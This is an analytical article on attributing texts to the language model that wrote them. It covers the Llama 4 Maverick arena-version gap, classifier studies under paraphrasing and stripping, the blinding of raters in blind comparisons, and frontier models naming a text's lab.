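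The two versions also ranked far apart. The Decoder reports that the experimental version fell from second to fifth place with style control, which at the time adjusted for length and formatting. On 12 April, the public version ranked 32nd.

Length and formatting appear to explain only three of those thirty places, but ranks are a poor measure of their effect. The Decoder notes that many models' scores were very close together, so a small change in score could move a model many places. The April correction also ignored emojis and tone. When Arena later included them, the experimental version dropped and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose. Some of the gap may also exist because the public version gave worse answers, and a style correction should not remove that part.

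Several testers had reported that Maverick did worse elsewhere than on LMArena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the variable quality on services that had not yet set the model up properly. That might explain some poor answers, but probably not the missing emojis.

A regular visitor could probably have learnt to recognise the experimental version after seeing Maverick's name under a few of its cheerful, emoji-filled replies.

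But the case doesn't show that voters did this. The published battles record which reply they preferred, not which model they thought they were reading. The users who noticed the difference between the two versions already knew that both were Maverick, so they didn't have to identify the model.

The case shows that a recognisable style can belong to one version of a model rather than to the whole brand. Someone who knew Maverick from downloading the public version would have expected shorter, more formal replies, and could easily have failed to recognise the version on Arena. Someone who had learnt its style on Arena could just as easily have failed to recognise the public version once the site added it.

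## Closely related models and rewritten responses

The two versions of Maverick were easy to tell apart because one was much chattier. Most related models differ less, and an organiser can edit or rewrite the answers before anyone rates them. How well a classifier can identify the model depends on how similar the candidates are and which clues the editing removes.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested identification on both closely related models and rewritten responses. Its main experiment used one model from each of eight families: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 32B. Each model answered 799 open-ended prompts at a temperature of 1.0, which is random enough that a model rarely gives the same long answer twice. About 95% of the answers were longer than 50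 words.

The researchers divided the prompts into five groups, trained a logistic regression on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. They kept all eight answers to a prompt in the same group, so the training data never included answers to the test prompts. With eight equally common candidates, chance accuracy is 12.5%.

### Four kinds of evidence

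The classifier used four sets of features, separately and together:

- Behavioural features describe how an answer is laid out. There are 25 of them, including its length, the number of headings and list items, the punctuation, and how often it repeats a run of two or three words.
- Stylometric features describe vocabulary and grammar, such as the variety of words, the share of pronouns and linking words, and sequences of up to three parts of speech.
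- Lexical features are the TF-IDF values of words, pairs of words, and runs of three to five characters.
- Semantic features are the 1,536 numbers of an embedding from an OpenAI model.

When Modarres and colleagues removed formatting and punctuation, the accuracy of the "semantic" embeddings fell, so these embeddings must capture some style as well as meaning.

### Removing the clues in layers

The researchers then removed clues in three cumulative steps. First they cut 15 words from each end of every answer longer than 50 words (and fewer from shorter ones), which removed most stock openings and closings. Next they removed headings, list markers, bold type and other formatting. Finally they put everything in lower case and deleted punctuation, symbols and emojis.

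They also had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every original answer in full, and then put the paraphrases through the same three steps. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Version of the answers | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Beginning and end trimmed | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
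| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Paraphrased in full | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrased, then stripped in all three steps | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

After the third step, an answer is one long string of lower-case words, yet the classifier still identifies the right model two times out of three. Each step lowers accuracy with the combined features by four or five points. Cutting at most 30 words lowers accuracy slightly more than removing all the formatting, so the first and last lines of an answer contain a surprising amount of evidence for their length.

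Accuracy with the behavioural features falls much further, from 52.4% to 25.6%. By that stage the only features left are essentially length and repetition, which together are still about twice as accurate as chance. Voters are most likely to notice headings, dashes and emojis, so removing them probably reduces a person's accuracy more than the program's.

Paraphrasing alone left the combined accuracy at 71.9%. This is partly because GPT-4o mini was instructed to keep the facts, tone and broad arrangement of paragraphs and lists, and to stay within about 15% of the original length. Accuracy from the behavioural features therefore fell by only four points.

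Stripping and paraphrasing seem to remove different clues. Stripping alone lowers accuracy by 14.4 points and paraphrasing alone lowers it by 9.5. If these losses simply added up, accuracy after both would be 57.5%. The measured accuracy is 55.9%, more than four times the chance level.

Sun and colleagues had reported 91.4% on paraphrased answers, but with five candidate models and more than fifteen times as many training answers from each, so the gap between the two studies doesn't show that newer models write more alike. Modarres and colleagues seem to have retrained their classifier on each version of the text, so their figures apply to a classifier trained on edited answers. A voter who had seen only the originals would presumably find the edited ones harder to identify.

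### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The highest accuracy on raw text came from a different method. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers and subtracted that average from each one:

e′ₘ = eₘ − (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₈) / 8

Here eₘ is the embedding of model m's answer. This raised the accuracy with embeddings from 66.0% to 83.8%, slightly higher than the accuracy with all four sets of ordinary features combined.

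Subtracting the models' average for each question helps a classifier identify which model wrote a response. Suppose, for example, that one number in the embedding depends mainly on the topic. Models A, B and C get 10, 11 and 12 on a recipe question, and 50, 51 and 52 on a tax question. From the raw numbers, a classifier can tell whether the answer is about food or tax, but very little about who wrote it. After subtraction, the three models get −1, 0 and 1 on both questions, so −1 indicates model A whatever the topic.

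With only two answers, the average lies halfway between them and the formula becomes

e′(A) = (e(A) − e(B)) / 2 and e′(B) = (e(B) − e(A)) / 2

After the subtraction, each answer is described only by how it differs from the other. In tests with two candidate models, this raised the embeddings' accuracy from 70.7% to 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and from 79.5% to 92.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

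A rater in a blind pairwise comparison also sees two answers to one prompt, and a terse reply may well look terser next to a long one. But Modarres and colleagues tested only programs, so their result doesn't show that a second answer helps people identify models. Unlike an Arena voter, their classifier also had a list of the candidate models and had been trained on those models' answers to hundreds of earlier prompts.

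### Models from the same family

The eight models in the main test all came from different families. To test how well the method separates related models, the researchers trained a new classifier for each pair of models within a family and for each of three pairs made up of a teacher and a student distilled from it. Chance accuracy is 50% for every pair. The table gives the accuracy of the combined features in percent, on raw answers and on answers that GPT-4o mini paraphrased and the researchers then stripped.

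| Pair | Raw | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 64.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B | 74.6 | 65.6 |
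| Gemma 2 27B and its student Gemma 2 2B | 77.9 | 62.8 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B | 99.6 | 83.1 |

The raw figures are uncertain by a few points, since an appendix to the same paper gives different values for these pairs, by up to 2.8 points.

The classifier would be unreliable for someone trying to push one version of Llama up a ranking. Even on the easiest Llama pair, with only two versions to choose from, it is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Paraphrasing and stripping then remove most of its remaining advantage over guessing. Each test has about 1,600 answers, so random guessing would rarely score above 52.5%. An accuracy of 54.7% is therefore probably a real signal, but it is nearly useless for identifying which model wrote a single reply.

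A difference in size doesn't reliably predict how different two models sound. The Llama pair that was hardest to tell apart differs almost ninefold in size. Outside the distillation tests, the easiest pair to tell apart from any single family was two releases of Mistral Small, which have the same number of parameters. The classifier told them apart 94.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the two Claude models, 79.4% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and 66.7% for two releases of DeepSeek-V4 Flash. A new release can evidently change a model's writing a lot or hardly at all.

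The results for teachers and students don't contradict the experiment in which training on the same ChatGPT dialogues made two models hard to tell apart, because that experiment compared two students with each other. A student can take on much of its teacher's style and still differ from it, since a smaller model may copy imperfectly and its developer may train it further.

The 99.6% score for Mistral NeMo and its student is weak evidence that distillation in general leaves a distinctive style, because one model must have written much longer answers or repeated itself much more. After the researchers removed all formatting and punctuation, the pair could be separated 98.4% of the time using behavioural features alone, which by then measured little besides length and repetition. GPT-4o mini's paraphrases cut the behavioural score to 73.1% even before any stripping. It was told to keep the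 length roughly the same, so it may have removed repetition.

### Light fine-tuning

A cheap way to fine-tune a model is LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small correction ΔW to add to them. Modarres and colleagues varied how much of the correction they added:

W = W₀ + α ΔW

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fully adapted one. Corrections for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained on 1,200 mathematics problems, using two different collections. The adapted models were then given the same 799 general prompts as before.

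The adapted models became easier to distinguish from the originals as the adaptation strength α increased. Averaged over all strengths, the accuracy of telling adapted from original using lexical features was 60.2% for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen. Brief training on mathematics therefore changed how both models answered general prompts, and it changed Qwen's answers more.

Neighbouring strengths, such as α = 0.4 and α = 0.6, were much harder to separate, at 51.5% for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen. A developer could therefore change a model's style substantially through a series of small updates, each hard to detect.

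### How much text, and for what task

Short extracts carry much less evidence. The researchers tested this on the eight families with paraphrased and stripped text, using only answers of at least 400 words so that every extract came from the same set of answers. Accuracy was about 22% with fifty words from the beginning or middle of an answer, about 27% with fifty words from the end, and about 50% with the whole answer.

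The end was more useful than the beginning, even though Sun and colleagues' classifier could learn a lot from a chatbot's first word. Stripping had already cut 15 words from each end, which is usually enough to remove an opening such as "Certainly! Here is a list", but a closing summary or an offer of further help can run on for several sentences.

The type of prompt affected accuracy even more. One of the study's four prompt sets has 40 prompts for each of five tasks. On raw answers to these prompts, a classifier trained on the other three sets was 95.3% accurate for arguments and advice, 87.8% for creative writing and 84.7% for explanations. Accuracy fell to 39.4% when the prompt supplied four notes to combine into one text, and to 35.9% when it supplied a passage to rewrite. Those prompts already contained the content and much of the wording, which left less room for each model's own style.

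The averages don't show how much the results varied between models. On the task with four notes, the classifier found all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 36 of Maverick's, but only 6 of GPT-4.1's. These figures don't count false alarms, so a classifier that labelled every doubtful answer "Claude" would also find all of Claude's.

This suggests that an organiser can hide a model's identity better by choosing the right task than by editing the answers. Unedited answers to these two constrained tasks were harder to attribute than paraphrased and stripped answers were in the main test. The comparison is rough, because the main test used all four sets of prompts for training, and the averages for the constrained tasks come from only 320 answers each. Comparing models on constrained tasks would also show only which model is better at reworking supplied text.

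Holding out the set used for testing lowered accuracy from 81.4% to an average of 75.5% across the four sets. That average somewhat overstates the method's performance, because two of the four sets are samples from the same collection. Accuracy was 84.2% and 81.4% on those two and about 68% on each of the others.

### From one language to another

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini translate the prompts into Persian and Mandarin Chinese. Classifiers trained and tested in the same language did at least as well on raw answers as in English, scoring 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese. They also scored higher than in English on paraphrased and stripped answers, at 66.5% and 67.3%. One possible reason is that GPT-4o mini changed the English answers more when it paraphrased them, but the researchers didn't test this.

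Little of this carries over to another language. A classifier trained on English answers identified the model behind 39.0% of Chinese answers and 34.8% of Persian ones, while one trained on Persian answers did so for only 19.7% of English ones. All three figures are above the 12.5% expected by chance. The classifiers couldn't use lexical features, which depend on the words and script of one language, and the part-of-speech tagger was made for English, so better tools might improve accuracy.

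Subtracting the average embedding of the models' answers helped here too, raising the embeddings' average accuracy across all six combinations of training and test language from 30.6% to 53.0%. Some of what distinguishes these models, such as which points they make, apparently carries over from one language to another. Still, knowing Claude's stock phrases in English would do little to help a voter recognize its answers in Persian.

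### Rewriting answers to blind the raters

Organisers of blind comparisons can use the same methods to hide which model wrote each response, though three medical studies describe much milder measures. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, one researcher put 90 answers from three models into the same font, spacing and heading style. The answers kept their original wording, lists and headings.

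*Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* describes a standard template without names, logos or timestamps, but acknowledges that raters might still have recognised a model's style. *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* acknowledges the same risk and notes that the way a chatbot presents its sources could also reveal which one it is. Its researchers labelled six chatbots "Model 1" to "Model 6" and didn't formally randomise their order within each question. If each label stood for the same chatbot throughout, a rater who recognised Model 3 once would have known which chatbot it was in all later questions.

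None of these measures changes the wording, so a classifier in the eight-family test would still have had most of its evidence. Paraphrasing does change the wording, but it replaces each model's style with the rewriter's. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured this on personal stories by human writers. The average effect size was 1.11 standard deviations with a prompt to improve the text, 1.16 with a prompt only to rewrite it, and 0.76 with an instruction to preserve the author's voice. The last figure is just below the usual threshold for a large effect.

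Rewriting a response to hide which model wrote it may also remove style that raters should be judging. For example, style is a large part of what makes one wedding speech better than another. Keeping more of the original voice preserves more of that style but also leaves more clues to the model's identity.

### What rewriting does to quality

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, measured the cost with reward models. A reward model is a program that scores answers, usually trained to predict which ones people prefer. The researchers started with pairs in which one answer was known to be better, had Llama 3 70B paraphrase the prompt and both answers, and checked whether the reward model still preferred the better one. They also trained a second reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The figures are percentages for the original pairs and percentage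 points for the drops:

| Type of pair | Standard model, original accuracy | Standard model, drop after paraphrasing | Second model, drop after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

A drop of 5 points means at least 5 verdicts in 100 changed from right to wrong. That could matter a good deal in a ranking where neighbouring models are nearly tied.

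Accuracy may have dropped because Llama damaged the better answer, or because the reward model relied on wording that shouldn't have mattered. The second reward model's smaller drops on chat and safety suggest that reliance on wording was partly responsible. But the second model was also less accurate on the original pairs, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Subtracting each model's drop from its original accuracy gives about 89% for both on paraphrased chat.

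The study also doesn't show how people would react. Compared with a reward model, they may be less sensitive to small changes in wording or more easily swayed by fluent prose. Wu and colleagues also paraphrased the prompt, so some of the loss may be unrelated to the answers.

Other evidence suggests that a careful paraphrase usually keeps the meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite 400 answers with as little overlap in wording as possible. Of the 40 rewrites checked by hand, 39 were valid. The exception came from a prompt with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country, which can't be reworded without becoming wrong. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged nine as possibly invalid. Those nine could affect up to 4.5% of the 200 pairs, since one bad paraphrase is enough to make a comparison invalid.

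How much paraphrasing distorts a comparison also depends on what the rater is judging. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the better answer is the one that meets a particular user's requirements, and reward models' preferences persisted after paraphrasing. This makes sense because a paraphrase that keeps the content still meets those requirements. Paraphrasing would probably distort a comparison of jokes or poems more.

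Rewriting can also improve an answer. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the spelling anyway. A reward model's score for one review full of typos rose from −7.6 to −5.6, although the first letter should have made no difference.

To solve this, they rewrote each text twice and compared the two rewrites with each other, so that both had corrected spelling. Similarly, rewriting both answers in a blind comparison keeps changes that the two share, such as a tidier layout, from setting them apart. It doesn't help when only one answer had faults, because a rewriter that fixes them narrows the gap the rater is supposed to see.

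Asking a model for lighter edits doesn't reliably preserve a response's meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini's revisions of human essays changed their meaning more than people's own revisions did, even when it was told to make minimal edits. Very small edits do seem to preserve quality. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced two words per answer with synonyms, and human raters judged the two versions equally good. But such edits would do little to stop a trained classifier from identifying the model. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased about a third of the sentences in each answer, accuracy across the eight families fell by less than four points, to 77.9%.

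A direct test on people would be fairly simple. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, recommends that arenas randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers and see whether the votes change. An organiser could test paraphrases the same way, by showing half the raters the original pair of answers and the other half the rewritten pair.

The result would be hard to interpret. If raters changed their minds about a pair, the rewriting might have damaged the better answer or stopped them from voting for a brand they recognised. Pairs with a known better answer, like those Wu and colleagues used, would help separate these explanations, because damage would make raters choose the worse answer more often. Asking each rater to guess which models wrote the answers would show whether the rewriting had hidden the models' identities.

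## Frontier models that name the lab from a single text

The classifiers described so far all needed labelled replies from the models they had to identify. Someone with access to one of the strongest chatbots may be able to do without labelled replies by pasting in a text and asking who wrote it.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this with five models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The researchers call these frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable available. They gave each model the hardest kind of open-set attribution task, in which it saw a single text and had no candidate list, web search, samples of any model's writing or training for the task.

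### The test

The texts came from 34 models, called the writers here, and the five models that guessed are called the detectors. The writers were released between September 2024 and October 2026 by 11 labs: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Cohere, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, xAI and Zhipu.

Each writer received 25 prompts for short stories, 25 for news articles and 25 for opinion pieces. The news prompts gave the topic and length of a real article from October 2026, and the opinion prompts gave a topic, a question to argue about, a date and a length. After a few refusals, 2,542 texts remained. The median story was 2,008 words long, the median news article 874 and the median opinion piece 1,008.

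For five of the writers, the researchers reused stories that were already public. A detector might have seen these stories in training, but they make up only about 5% of the texts.

The prompt told the detector to name the developer, the model family and the version as precisely as it could. It also asked for a list of telling features with quotations, an account of how the evidence compared, the deciding factor and a confidence between 0 and 1. These are the results, in percent:

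| Detector | Right lab: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right lab: other eight labs | Right lab: all texts | Right family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

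Fable 5.2 got the lab wrong for only two of the 973 texts from the three biggest labs. Its overall score is much lower because 21 of the 34 writers came from the other eight labs, so a different mix of writers would have given a very different score.

DeepSeek's score is worse than it looks, because always answering "Alibaba" would have been right 14.8% of the time, since Alibaba made five of the models that wrote the texts. DeepSeek answered "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" for nearly every text and never named Google.

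Sol had much the same tendency. It recognised 82.7% of OpenAI's texts, 68.2% of Anthropic's and 32.1% of Google's. Yet in another experiment in the same paper, Sol matched Opus 5.5 at telling human-written text from machine-written text. Evidently, a model that can detect machine-written text can't necessarily identify which model wrote it.

### What an answer of "Anthropic" is worth

Fable 5.2 recognised nearly all of the texts from the three big labs, but it was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI".

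The reason is that Fable 5.2 also gave these two names to most texts by xAI and MiniMax, about half of Zhipu's and over a third of Moonshot's. When it named one of the eight smaller labs, it was right 79% of the time, so these rarer answers were more reliable, even though it missed most of the texts by those labs.

These percentages would change with the mix of texts. If the texts had come only from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, nearly every answer would have been right. On a site such as Arena, which also shows models from many other labs, a text identified as Anthropic's could easily come from a Chinese model that writes like Claude.

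The same thing happened with Sun and colleagues' classifier, which usually labeled text as ChatGPT's when it came from a model that wasn't on its list. The classifier could only choose from that list, whereas Fable 5.2 could answer "Moonshot" and did so nearly every time for some Moonshot models.

### Why the version is so hard to name

Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by the three oldest models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Cohere's Command A, which were all released before mid-2025. The published totals imply that it did so for about a quarter of the texts by the seven models from the second half of 2025. For the 24 models released in 2026, it did so for one text out of 1,792. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the model for about half of the texts by the three oldest models and for none of those by the 2026 models.

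The 64% is close to the highest score possible, given that Fable 5.2 attributed only 21.3% of Command A's texts to Cohere. When it named the right lab for these three writers, it also named the right version about nine times in ten.

A detector of this kind can use only what it learned in training. It can learn about a model only after the model is public, when people post its replies, often with its name attached, and write about its habits. Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so it would hardly have known the name GPT-6 Astra, which was released that September. Desai and colleagues report that the detectors usually named an older model from the same lab instead.

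A missing name can't be the whole explanation, because eight of the 2026 writers came out before June and Fable 5.2 still identified at most one of their roughly 600 texts. Those eight had been public for at most five months, so Fable 5.2's training data probably contained little of their writing.

The researchers found a similar pattern with human writers. Given a Reddit comment, Fable 5.2 could name the account that wrote it 69% of the time if the user had more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of the time if the user had none.

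Being public for a while isn't enough to make a model recognisable, though. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 came out in July 2025, and Fable 5.2 recognised only 5.4% of its texts as Zhipu's. Presumably far less text by GLM-4.5 than by ChatGPT is in circulation. Pangram, a company that sells a detector for AI text, has estimated each model's share of such text, and the researchers note that the gap between the three big labs and the rest fits this estimate.

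The detectors' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they named the right version. Argon gave a confidence of at least 0.85 on about 90% of the texts from the three big labs. That confidence was supposed to cover the whole answer, including the version, but Argon named the exact model for only about 180 of the 2,542 texts.

A detector can still name the lab behind a new model. Opus 5.5 attributed texts by GPT-6.1 Sol to OpenAI and texts by Gemini 4 Argon to Google, although both models came out after it did. Some of the style of each lab's models must carry over from one version to the next.

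In blind comparisons of unreleased models, a codename might not hide the company from a voter who pastes the reply into a strong chatbot, at least if the company is one of the three. The chatbot would be almost no help to someone trying to push a particular version up the ranking.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the name Claude

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max, MiniMax M3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash to GPT.

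Earlier models from some of these labs had been much easier to place. The table shows how often each detector named the right lab, in percent:

| Writer | Released | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (0905) | September 2025 | 57.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93.3 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77.3 | 29.3 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
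| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 80.0 | 53.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 89.3 | 68.0 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 0.0 |

One explanation is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's outputs, so K3 may now write like Claude, and a detector that labels its text "Claude" is detecting a real similarity. The other is that the detector can't recognise the new model's writing and defaults to a lab whose writing it recognises well.

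The table fits the second explanation better than it may seem to, because all the sharp drops come after June 2026, Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff. A detector that had never seen Kimi K3 might guess a famous lab regardless of how K3 writes.

But Qwen's writing probably changed with Qwen3.8. Fable 5.2 can't have been trained on much text from Qwen3.6 27B either, because that model came out only two months before the cutoff, yet it still named Alibaba for 89.3% of that model's texts. It must have relied on traits shared with earlier Qwen models. If Qwen3.8 had kept those traits, Fable 5.2 should have recognised it too, just as Opus 5.5 recognised new models from OpenAI and Google.

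Desai and colleagues also examined the detectors' explanations. When the detectors attributed texts by downloadable models to Claude, they usually cited few of the traits that set Claude apart, which suggests that Claude was a fallback guess. The exceptions were texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in which all three detectors noted the same dry wit that they found in Claude. Opus 5.5 also mentioned endings that return to the opening, and Argon mentioned dashes with spaces around them and asides in brackets.

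Detectors that attribute a text to Claude don't automatically list Claude's traits to justify the answer. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed 88% and 93% of Kimi K2's texts to Claude, but they found far fewer of Claude's traits in those texts than in K3's.

In an appendix, the researchers used stylometric analysis to test whether the whole pattern came from detectors defaulting to familiar names. They found the same shifts in style, which remained after they removed the dense, information-heavy manner that recent models from many labs share. This is stronger evidence than the explanations, because measurements of the text don't depend on which labs are familiar to a detector.

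Both explanations seem to be right, for different models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do resemble Claude, while the Claude label on a text by Kimi K2 was probably a default guess.

### Whether the resemblance comes from distillation

A resemblance between models doesn't show what caused it. Desai and colleagues say only that their results are "consistent with" distillation, and they cite several claims by others. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and later accused Zhipu and Alibaba too. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The US government says in an advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5.

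Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its claims aren't independent evidence. Musk's testimony is more persuasive because he was speaking about his own company.

The match between these claims and the detectors' errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. Alibaba and MiniMax have been accused of distilling both Claude and GPT, so the detectors would have matched some report by naming either one. Moonshot and Zhipu are a better test, because the claims cited for them concern only Claude, and the detectors did name Claude.

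Models sometimes misidentify themselves. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes short identity questions put to 190 models without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a name that didn't match their official one at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Kimi K2.5 gave its name as Claude, but Fable 5.2 used style to attribute 93.3% of K2.5's texts to its actual developer, Moonshot.

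Both clues seem to mislead with Kimi K3. A participant in another forum discussion, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, says that K3 claimed to be Claude in 40% of direct queries, though this figure should be treated with caution. They doubt that plain distillation explains it, because a developer could replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data. One suggestion is that a model may adopt "Claude" more readily than "ChatGPT" because Claude is an ordinary human name. That could explain why K3 gives the wrong name, but it wouldn't explain the dashes and dry wit in its writing.

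### How the detectors describe GPT, Claude and Gemini

Since every answer came with reasons, the researchers could pool them into a profile of each lab. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon gave broadly similar descriptions:

| Models | Content and tone | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence, likes aphorisms | Curly quotation marks; no comma before the last item in a list |
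| Claude | Treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit, ends quietly | Spaces around dashes |
| Gemini | Piles up adjectives and clichés, invents named sources and quotations in news articles | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

Fable 5.2 and Argon cited the punctuation more than twice as often as Opus 5.5 did. In one example, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a story about two brothers adrift at sea to Gemini 3 Flash. It cited the clipped, aphoristic endings, which it said several models write, and the mixed apostrophes, which it described as much more specific to Gemini. It called the exact version a best guess.

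The profiles describe a lab's texts on average more reliably than they identify the source of a single text. The published comparison of Opus 5.5 and Argon included a trait only if it came up in at least 25% of a lab's texts of one kind, and at least 15 percentage points and 1.5 times more often than for any other lab. A trait that a detector noted in 25% of Claude's news articles and 10% of everyone else's would qualify, but on its own it would multiply the odds that Claude wrote an article by only 2.5.

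Many of the traits also appear mainly in one kind of writing. The detectors identified GPT's missing comma and Claude's spaced dashes mainly in news articles, and GPT's one-line paragraphs in stories. A voter who learnt these habits might not see them in a recipe or an explanation of a tax rule.

The organiser of a blind comparison could convert every quotation mark and dash to a standard form in seconds. That would remove some of the most specific clues without changing the wording, and a rater would hardly notice. It wouldn't hide a habit of inventing sources or of being fair to opponents, which raters may well want to judge.

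### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A detector can give the right answer and cite a feature that is really in the text, even if that feature didn't affect the answer. You can test whether it did by changing the feature and asking again.

In their experiment on human and machine writing, Desai and colleagues tested whether dates affected Opus 5.5's verdicts. The model sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. The researchers took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. Opus 5.5 gave each document one verdict on its prose and one on its ideas. At most four of the 190 verdicts of each kind changed, about as many as when the researchers ran the original documents twice.

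The dates therefore made little difference to Opus 5.5's verdicts, even though it cited them as evidence. They had more effect on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Changing the years switched 29 of its verdicts about who had supplied the ideas from human to AI, compared with 8 when it reread the unchanged documents.

In the same experiment, different detectors agreed well on which features a text had, but less well on which of those features decided the answer. For prose, the overlap between Opus 5.5 and Sol was 0.76 out of 1 for the evidence they cited and 0.63 for the deciding factors. This agreement suggests that the features are present in the text, but it can't show that they caused the answer.

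Asking a detector to explain its answer may still improve its reasoning. When the prompt required structured evidence, Sol became more than ten percentage points better at recognising a person's ideas in machine-written text. It didn't get better at judging who wrote the prose, the task closer to naming a model.

So the profiles are good descriptions of the features these detectors pick up, or at least mention. The experiments that removed words, formatting or punctuation and measured accuracy again are better evidence of which features identify a model. A similar test here would replace Gemini's mixed quotation marks with GPT's curly ones and check whether the answer changed from Google to OpenAI.

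### From long compositions to chat replies

These texts were mostly long, and all were complete pieces of writing, whereas a chat reply may be three sentences about a spreadsheet formula.

Length made little difference within the test. Argon identified the correct lab among the three big ones for 94.7% of texts between 500 and 999 words, and for about 99% of longer ones. Opus 5.5 stayed near 98% throughout. But only 29 of the 973 texts had fewer than 500 words. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 got all 29 right, and Argon got 28. Those results are encouraging, but a detector that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 29 right about 5% of the time.

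The kind of task may matter more than the length of the text. Modarres and colleagues' classifier did far worse on rewritten passages than on arguments and advice. Stories and opinion pieces leave the characters, examples and jokes open, so they are probably among the easiest texts to attribute.

Chat replies have clues that a news article lacks, such as a stock opening, bullet points or an offer of further help. These could partly make up for their shorter length. Accuracy on short chat replies has not been established, and it could be higher or lower than this test suggests.

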